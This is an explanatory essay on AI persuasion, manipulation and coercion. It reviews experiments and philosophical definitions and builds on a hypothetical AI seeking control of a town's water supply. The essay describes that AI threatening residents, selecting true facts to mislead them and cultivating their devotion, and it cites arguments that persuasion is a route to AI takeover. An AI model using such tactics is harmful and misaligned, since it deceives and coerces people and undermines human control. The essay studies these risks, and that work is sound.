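# How advanced AI could persuade, manipulate or coerce people, and whether people would adopt its values

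## Kinds of influence and kinds of change in a person

An AI system in conversation can change what people do, what they believe and what they favour. Researchers in psychology, political science and AI safety study how strong this influence is. They usually have volunteers chat with a model about a policy, then compare their opinions with those of people who chatted about something else. Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned in *Artificial Influence* that highly persuasive systems, once common, could help bring about "a loss of human control of our own future". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that current models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. Such studies test whether an AI can influence people. Far fewer researchers have tested whether people would then come to want what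 the AI wants.

Suppose a town must vote on whether to give an AI system permanent control of its water and power supply. The system already handles the billing and some of the pumps, and it reliably picks actions that bring it closer to controlling the rest. It needs a simple majority, which it could win in at least four ways.

The AI could argue its case by publishing ten years of leak and outage records, setting its cost forecasts beside the council's and answering residents' objections one at a time. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, which means changing a person's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Simon (2026) separates persuasion from other kinds of influence in the same way in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

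The system could manipulate people, which means influencing them by bypassing or misusing their judgement. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, several of which the system could use in the town. It could exaggerate the benefits of the handover and play down the costs. It could tell a wavering resident that her neighbours will shun anyone who votes no, nag her every evening until she gives in, or make her doubt her own grasp of the issue until she relies on its advice.

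The system could appeal to emotions such as fear, pride or affection. It might describe a January night without heating, or tell a lonely resident who has talked to it daily for a year how much it hopes to go on looking after her. Emotional appeals can be persuasion or manipulation. If blackouts are likely, fear of them is reasonable and the appeal works much as a reason does. The system is manipulating people if it stirs up more fear than the risk warrants.

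The system could also coerce people, which means getting them to act by threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be. For example, a system that runs some of the pumps can announce that pressure in the eastern district will drop if the vote fails. Residents who give in may still think the handover is a terrible idea.

Writers use the terms "persuasion", "manipulation" and "coercion" differently. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power distinct from persuasion, coercion and physical force, but concedes that the boundaries are hard to draw. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, applies "persuasion" to all directed social influence, including deception, whether it shifts beliefs, preferences, emotional states, attention or identity. Burtell and Woodside count as persuasion any process by which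 an AI system alters its users' beliefs, intended or not. So a claim about how good AI is at persuasion may concern argument alone or every kind of influence short of violence or the threat of it.

### What can change in a resident

A yes vote is an act that may rest on beliefs, attitudes and values. A belief might be that the system would halve the number of outages. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes a particular thing, here the handover. A value, such as thrift, safety or self-government, is something a person cares about for its own sake, and it guides many attitudes and choices. The psychological overview *Values* (2015) describes values as structures that guide choices by evoking principles of right and wrong and a sense of priorities. Groups can also hold values, whereas psychologists seldom speak of a group's attitudes.

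A person's beliefs, attitudes, values and actions can change separately. Suppose Ruth, a resident, opposes the handover because she cares a great deal about self-government, and the system then convinces her that the council could take the supply back whenever it liked. She now favours the handover and votes for it. Her belief, attitude and action have changed, but she still values self-government, which is why the new belief changed her vote. If someone told her the handover was permanent, she would probably oppose it again. Much successful persuasion may work this way, and it leaves the persuader dependent on what people already care about.

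Experiments also show that persuasion can affect people's attitudes and actions differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, and then gave them the chance to sign under their own names. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that raised support for a petition most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

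A correlation over eight or fifteen data points could miss a moderate link, but other results in the same experiments make the split between attitudes and signatures more believable. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for shifting attitudes and the worst for producing signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. If the system in the town needs only votes, it might do better to rouse residents who already like it than to convert its opponents. But signing a petition is a small act, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for one as serious as giving up the water supply.

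"Attitude" has a fairly narrow meaning in such studies. Burtell and Woodside cite a 1953 distinction by Hovland and colleagues between an opinion, which is a person's usual answer to a specific question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. Survey ratings measure opinions more directly than attitudes. In the contest with debaters, a person's attitude was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100 on a single stance, such as whether the UK should keep the monarchy. Neither that experiment nor the one with petitions measured people's values.

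### Compliance, identification and internalisation

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman asked how deeply influence changes a person and what keeps the change in place. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, set out the three processes named in the title. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, explained that the scheme began with only two, public conformity and private acceptance. Religious converts and people who had gone through "brainwashing" fitted neither, because their beliefs had really changed but the new beliefs still depended heavily on outside support.

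Compliance is doing what someone wants, without agreeing, to gain a reward or avoid punishment. Identification is adopting someone's view because of one's bond with them or a wish to be like them. Internalisation, as Kelman uses the word, is accepting influence because the proposal fits one's existing values. Each draws on a different source of power and appears under different conditions.

| | Compliance | Identification | Internalisation (Kelman's sense) |
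|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the influencer's power | Control over rewards and punishments | Attractiveness as a partner or model | Credibility: expertise and trustworthiness |
| When the change shows | When the influencer can observe the person | When the relationship is on the person's mind | When the person's values bear on the issue |
| Why a resident votes yes | The system could cut her supply | The companion she talks to every night hopes she will | She prizes safety and trusts the evidence that the supply would be safer |

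Kelman's work gives a reason to doubt that an AI seeking control would want the deepest change it could get. People who have internalised a society's standards judge the demands of authority for themselves, so their obedience is conditional. People at the level of identification need less watching than those who merely comply, and they question less than those who have internalised the standards. Kelman concludes that identification looks the most effective for whoever wants control. For example, a resident who supports the system because she values safe water will turn against it when the water goes bad, while one who supports it out of devotion may make excuses for it.

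Developmental psychologists use "internalisation" differently from Kelman. The chapter *Innovation and continuity in socialization, internalization, and acculturation* follows Kuczynski, Marshall and Schell (1997) in applying the word to ideas, values and practices that start outside a person and become part of that person's own thoughts and actions, so the value itself can be new. In Kelman's definition, the person takes in a belief or a way of acting that fits the values they already have. Ruth's change of mind about the handover could therefore count as internalisation for Kelman even though she has adopted none of the AI's values.

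The two uses are closer than they look. Stanford University's *Internalization process* gives the psychologists Ryan and Deci's definition, in which a person assimilates an outside value "to some degree" with values they already hold deeply. This resembles Kelman's condition of fit. But the developmental sense is the relevant one for whether people would adopt an AI's values. In that sense, a person comes to hold a value as their own, so that they endorse it, apply it to new cases, and keep it in the absence of the person or AI it came from.

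### Three tests of internalisation

Each part of that definition supplies a test. A value passes the test of persistence if it survives after the influencer has gone. If the system went offline for a year and residents stopped caring whether machines or people ran the supply, they had been complying or identifying. Experimenters can fairly easily apply this test to attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of a conversation with the model GPT-4o remained a month later. That change lasted, but it was in attitudes to particular policies, and remembering a fact could produce it without changing what anyone cares about.

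Transfer to new issues is harder to fake. A value guides choices that never came up while it was being taught, and Kelman found in an early experiment that attitudes people had adopted because of their values carried over more readily to other issues. If the system has taught residents to care that the most competent party decides, whoever that is, they should also apply that value when they choose a head teacher, a choice that doesn't involve AI. If they apply it only in votes about the system's own powers, they have acquired a loyalty or a habit rather than a value.

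A value passes the test of endorsement if the person stands by it knowing where it came from. For example, a resident might learn that the system spent two years cultivating her new taste for expert rule in order to win the vote. She may still think expert rule is right, or she may feel that someone has tampered with her. The 2026 experiments could not apply this test at the time of measurement because they withheld the necessary facts from participants. People in the contest with debaters did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and the models in the petition study were instructed to hide that they were trying to persuade.

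A value that passes all three tests is the person's own in a psychological sense, but the process that produced it may still have been unethical. Philosophers who write about free will imagine "global manipulation", in which a manipulator reprograms most or all of someone's mental states at once. That person might endorse the result wholeheartedly, because the manipulator would also have rewritten the standards she judges it by.

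### Why this matters for catastrophic risk

A common worry about advanced AI is that a system with aims of its own might take control from humanity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writes that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues, in reporting their contest with debaters, point out that the people who audit AI systems would be an especially awkward target. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Linch also warns that, even without a takeover, an AI could make the future worse by entrenching preferences that people would not have reached by better reflection.

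Changing values would matter more than winning a vote because the result would be harder to reverse. If the system wins by threat, residents will take the supply back as soon as they safely can. If it wins because they believe something false, they may reverse the decision when they learn the truth. If residents have come to want the system in charge, it does not need to defeat them, because none of them will wish to reverse the decision. They may even defend it against outsiders who do. Linch puts the persuasive abilities of present systems well within the human range, so this argument concerns what stronger ones might do.

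### How studies report the size of an effect

Suppose 200 residents take part in a trial. Half chat with the system about the handover (the treatment group) and half about gardening (the control group), and then everyone rates their support for the handover from 0 to 100. The treatment group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the effect is the difference, 8 points.

Whether 8 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers already vary. Many researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's answers are. If the SD here is 25 in both groups, the effect is 8/25, or 0.32 SD. This ratio is called Cohen's *d* when the difference between two groups' averages is divided by their pooled SD. The petition study used a similar ratio for its attitude measures, dividing the change in each person's rating by the SD of the ratings before.

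Percentage points can measure different things. For attitudes, they are steps on a rating scale. For petition signing, they are shares of participants, so a rise of 19.7 points means about 20 more signatures per hundred participants. In an experiment on charitable giving within the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, they were shares of a £1 bonus, so one point meant an extra penny donated per person.

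A shift in average rating also does not translate directly into votes. Suppose that the ratings in the town follow a bell curve and that everyone above 50 votes yes. Moving the average from 50 to 58 raises the yes vote from half to about 63 per cent, so yes wins. If the average had started at 30, the same 8 points would raise the yes vote from about 21 to 32 per cent, and yes would still lose.

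## Influence by argument

In December 2025 *Science* published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study up to then of how AI systems change minds in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, in about 91,000 conversations. The model had between two and ten turns to persuade the person of a stance the researchers chose. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive full pay, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

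The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the gap was 52 per cent. One likely reason is that people in a chat can raise the objections holding them back and get an answer.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that differed at each stage. They also varied the prompt (the written instructions a model receives) and the information it had about the person.

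| What the researchers varied | Added effect (points out of 100) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the first stage of training | 1.59 | Rose with size when post-training was the same |
| A newer release of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Post-training: a second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
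| Post-training: the model imitates successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, which could be chance | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent accurate, against 78 with other prompts |
| Information about the person | 0.43 | No separate figure |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. On the fitted trend, a model trained with a hundred times more computation than the largest of the time would be 3.19 points more persuasive, less than the gap between the two releases of GPT-4o. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among commercial models, which their makers had adjusted in different and undisclosed ways, bigger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

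The more successful kind of post-training used a reward model, a second model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would persuade the person. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuader about as good as a leading company's ordinary product of 2024. The method did much less for commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) put the largest gain from post-training at 51 per cent in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

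Personalisation never added more than a point to the models' persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used. But they gave the models only a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system that could draw on a year of someone's private conversations.

The researchers also tested eight styles of argument. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques that have worked well for human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a long, non-judgemental conversation about personal experience.

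The successful methods shared a high information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effect across all the conditions. Across the eight styles, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. This is good evidence that density increases persuasion, but not proof, because the researchers varied prompts and training rather than the number of claims itself.

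Accuracy tended to fall as models packed in more factual claims. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were more accurate than not, but the newest and most persuasive models did worse when told to pile up facts. David Rand, a co-author of the study, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs very many facts will use up the good ones and turn to worse ones. On this view, the errors are a by-product of the demand for facts. One experiment supports this: when researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government institute that ran much of the research, likewise warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones.

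Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Under those conditions, a model made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 6 claims in the average condition.

### Candidates in an election

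Opinions of famous politicians are harder to shift. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion before three national elections and published the results in *Nature*, also in December 2025. In the US test, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with a model that argued for one of the two (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). They knew that it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an average gain of 2 to 3 points out of 100 for the favoured candidate, about a third of which remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

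In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points, and views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted by double digits. The 2024 US presidential race moved least, perhaps because Americans had already heard most of what anyone could tell them about Trump. If so, argument works best where people know little and have not yet taken sides, as would be true of the vote on the town's water supply.

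Science News notes that the chats seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. Rand told Scientific American that the chats still shifted ratings much more than campaign advertisements usually do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which some chatted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In this direct comparison, however, the chats and videos were equally persuasive. Because a chat takes several minutes and a video takes at most one, a campaign might sensibly prefer the video.

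The election experiments do match the *Science* study on what persuades people. Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals. Their models also made false claims despite instructions to stick to facts, and in all three countries the models that backed right-wing candidates made more false claims.

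### AI against skilled humans

Until recently, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined existing experiments because their results conflicted. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.01 SD between AI and human persuaders. Results varied widely between studies, so the average may hide settings where AI was clearly more persuasive and others where it was less persuasive.

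The 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers was a much harder test for AI than most earlier ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy questions, which the debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue best. In most groups, the top-performing humans could win prizes of up to £1,000.

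| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
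| AI models | A prompt to supply information | About 13 |

No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

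Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made far more difference. Debaters had typically taken 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The AI's lead might also shrink in spoken conversation, where both sides have to keep to the pace of speech, but the experiments used only text.

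Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead over humans to information density. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very well. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI.

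But this explanation doesn't fit the tie well. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or shortening and delaying the AI's replies removed something else that had helped it persuade people. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

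The conditions also favored the AI in some ways. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer, and they were strangers to their listeners. A campaign worker with prepared text might do better, and so might a friend or a family doctor.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to get people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a method that had worked in their earlier study of petitions, where the stakes were also small.

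Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI fundraiser were no more generous with a new bonus about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect at best, and a persuader that wants a durable change would have to keep talking. Repetition may not be enough either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that finding from one field experiment.

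### Why people argue back less

People may be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. In experiments by Geoff Tomaino and a colleague, people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a human, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the person's initial opinion. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports that those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

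Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to win the other side over. Many participants in pilot studies thought that an AI has no real opinions or has fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Zakary Tormala and a colleague explain a similar result differently, as described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. They found that people were more open to opposing messages that supposedly came from an AI, and they attribute this to people considering AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

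The two explanations lead to different predictions about a system that openly pursues its own goal. If residents know that the AI is trying to gain control of the water supply, they have no reason to think it impartial, so the openness that Tormala describes should decrease. But they may still think it pointless to argue with a machine. Experiments on the best time to exercise cannot show which prediction is right, because participants have little to lose by giving way.

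People who stop arguing back probably also examine the AI's reasons less closely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people in their study little chance to think of objections. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little scrutiny to fade faster. But the AI's effect did not fade faster in the follow-up, where it kept 14 per cent of its original size, compared with 5 per cent for human persuaders.

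### Arguing for what is false

If people could spot bad evidence, it would be harder to persuade them of false claims than true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then chatted with a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

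The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99 per cent confident after the model supplied invented evidence. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence dropped to 10 per cent.

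That was an extreme case, but corrections worked in general. In both experiments, people who heard arguments for a theory and then the correction believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, they received the correction immediately, from a system that could identify exactly which claims were false, whereas in ordinary life people may never hear a correction.

The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguments in favour now raised it by only 4.6, compared with 11.9 for the same model without the instruction. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue in favour, it still had about two-thirds of its earlier effect.

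The effect also depended on the model. Costello and colleagues repeated the test with four newer systems and told them that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such requests, but three of the four developers had not. An AI with its own aims might not follow an instruction to be accurate.

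Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it had little effect on posting, even from models that had strongly raised belief in it. The posts were hypothetical, but the result fits with people wanting to be surer of a claim before they repeat it to others.

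Participants in the contest with debaters could not reliably tell true claims from false ones either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This is unsurprising, since people cannot check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation.

### How true statements mislead

GPT-4o could still use mostly accurate claims to raise belief in conspiracy theories, because it could choose which claims to present. Rand said in a news release that AIhub carried that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements.

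A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 independent facts bear on the claim that the handover would make the town's water supply more reliable. Ten favour the claim and ten count against it, all with equal strength. The AI shows a resident eight of the favourable facts and nothing else.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let each favourable fact have a ratio of 1.5, and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/1.5. A resident who starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. If she takes the eight facts for a fair sample, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 eight times:

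1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, so her new probability is 25.6 / (25.6 + 1) ≈ 96 per cent.

Each fact was true and she weighed each one correctly. But someone who saw all 20 would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and divide them by 1.5 ten times, and would stay at 50 per cent.

Now suppose she knows that the AI has 20 facts and will show her eight favourable ones whenever it can find eight, but she does not know how many of the 20 are favourable. From its presentation, she learns only that at least eight are. With these likelihood ratios, each fact has a 60 per cent chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. The chance of finding at least eight favourable facts among 20 is then about 98 per cent if the claim is true and 58 per cent if it is false. The presentation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.58, or about 1.7, and should raise her confidence in the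 claim from 50 to about 63 per cent.

Her conclusion depends on why the AI stopped at eight facts. If it would have shown every favourable fact it had, the other 12 must count against the claim. Her odds become 1.5⁸/1.5¹², or about 1 to 5, and her confidence in the claim should drop to 16 per cent. The same eight true statements can justify anything from strong doubt to near certainty, depending on how the AI selected them.

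The more facts an AI can choose from, the less the resident can learn from its selection. If there were 100 relevant facts instead of 20, the AI could almost always find eight to support either side, so she would learn almost nothing from the eight it chose and should stay at about 50 per cent. A language model has a vast number of facts available on almost any subject and can select from them faster than any human campaigner. Fact-checkers would find nothing to correct in what it told her, so someone would have to supply the facts it left out to undo the effect.

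## Manipulation and how to tell it from persuasion

If a system shows a resident only eight favourable facts, many people would say that it manipulated her, even though everything it told her was true. Philosophers disagree about why, and this matters in practice because researchers can't count manipulative messages, and lawmakers can't ban them, without a definition.

Four cases from the town's vote show where the main definitions differ.

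- A one-sided briefing: the system sends residents true facts in favour of the handover and none against it.
- An announced scare: the system says it is about to frighten people, then describes a week without heating in far more alarming detail than the small risk of a blackout warrants.
- A helpful default: the system signs households up for a free leak alarm unless they untick a box. Nearly all of them would want the alarm, and few notice the box.
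- Accidental flattery: training on users' ratings has given the system a habit of praising people's opinions. A resident who leans towards yes hears that she understands the issue unusually well, and becomes surer. Nobody planned this.

### Five definitions

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe online manipulation as using technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

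This fits the briefing, as long as residents don't realise that the system has left facts out. But people can often tell that they are being manipulated. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and companies that make subscriptions exhausting to cancel. The buyer and the subscriber may know what is going on. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that, if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, the victims become responsible for stopping it by learning to spot it.

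*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines manipulation as influence that does too little to engage people's capacity to think a choice over. His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines it as influence that does not respect that capacity. The change matters for the briefing, which gives residents plenty to reflect on but misuses their reflection by giving them a biased sample. The earlier definition would also seem to make the helpful default manipulative, because the default works by people leaving boxes alone, without reflection. Yet few people would complain about it.

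A third group of philosophers treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the subject, argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. On this account, the scare is manipulative even though the system announced it, because the fear is out of proportion. The leak alarm is not manipulative, because it leaves nobody with a false belief or a misplaced feeling.

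But nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't have to involve trickery. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure as manipulation, where pressure means making refusal unpleasant, but not enough to amount to coercion. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers most everyday examples but doesn't explain why two such different things are both called manipulation. Klenk adds that, in practice, a remedy for one kind of manipulation, such as a disclaimer, may not work against another.

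Klenk's own criterion is indifference. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect but its method was not chosen to show people their reasons. A fraudster who poses as someone's child in a text message may have no special wish to deceive and may simply use whatever works. The criterion can also apply to software without intentions, since the function of a "watch next" button may be to keep people watching. Klenk concedes that all generative AI might count as manipulative on this view, which would make the term useless for separating good systems from bad ones.

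Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by its effect on people's choices and beliefs rather than by how it produces that effect. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from the one they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. It is deceptive if it tends to move a belief away from the one they would hold in those conditions. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50 per cent chance and would settle on 70 per cent in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that raises their estimate to 95 per cent is deceptive even though it moved the estimate in the right direction, because the estimate was 20 points off and is now 25 points off.

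Tarsney's conditions are deliberately modest. They don't require anyone to decide what is good for the resident or assume that she reasons well, so developers can't make their own values the standard. But the test doesn't count a lie as manipulation if it leads to a choice the person would endorse. Suppose a resident plans to vote no, but would favour yes after a month of study. If the system wins her vote today with an invented leak record, it has deceived her about the leaks but, under this test, hasn't manipulated her vote. The test also takes her values as they stand, so it could miss a system that had first changed what she cares about.

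| Is it manipulation? | One-sided briefing | Announced scare | Helpful default | Accidental flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if residents don't know that facts are missing | No | Yes, if they miss the box | Yes, unless manipulation requires intent |
| Failure to engage reflection | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | No | No, because nobody meant to trick her |
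| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the system picked the facts for their effect | Yes, if it picked fear for its effect | Yes | Yes |
| Informed endorsement | Yes, if it moves her from the choice she would endorse | Same condition | No | Same condition |

Klenk's and Tarsney's definitions suit AI best because neither depends on intent. But Klenk's wrongly counts the helpful default as manipulation, while Tarsney's misses a lie that turns out well. An evaluator who wanted to catch most manipulation would use both, checking how a system chose its methods and what people ended up believing or doing.

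### Why intent is awkward for an AI

People rely on intent to tell a con artist from someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions at all. Tarsney points out that even if they do, people can't judge an AI's motives the way they judge one another's, with the help of introspection and thousands of years of shared experience. Tarsney also argues that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

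Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, replace the single question of intent with four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram with arrows from the system's reply to the resident's mood, from her mood to the rating she gives, and from that rating to the system's reward. The incentive exists if a path from the system's action to its reward runs through the person. The system may still never act on the incentive because its data or ability is limited.

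Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which doesn't assume a human-like mind, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. If residents stopped responding to praise, and the system switched to sympathy and regained its influence, that would be evidence of planning. If it kept praising them, the flattery would look more like a habit. Stricter definitions require that the system foresaw the result, which is hard to check because a language model has no readily accessible record of what it expects.

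Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple, because a resident whom the system nags every evening knows what it is doing and does not assent, but nobody has threatened her.

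To judge whether influence harmed someone, we have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without it. The second is hard to establish, because people's views change anyway and many changes do them good. Deciding whether a shift in someone's politics counts as harm is also a political judgment.

Incentive may be the most useful of the four to a developer, who can look for it in the training set-up and try to remove it before the system has manipulated anyone.

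### How training on approval can reward manipulation

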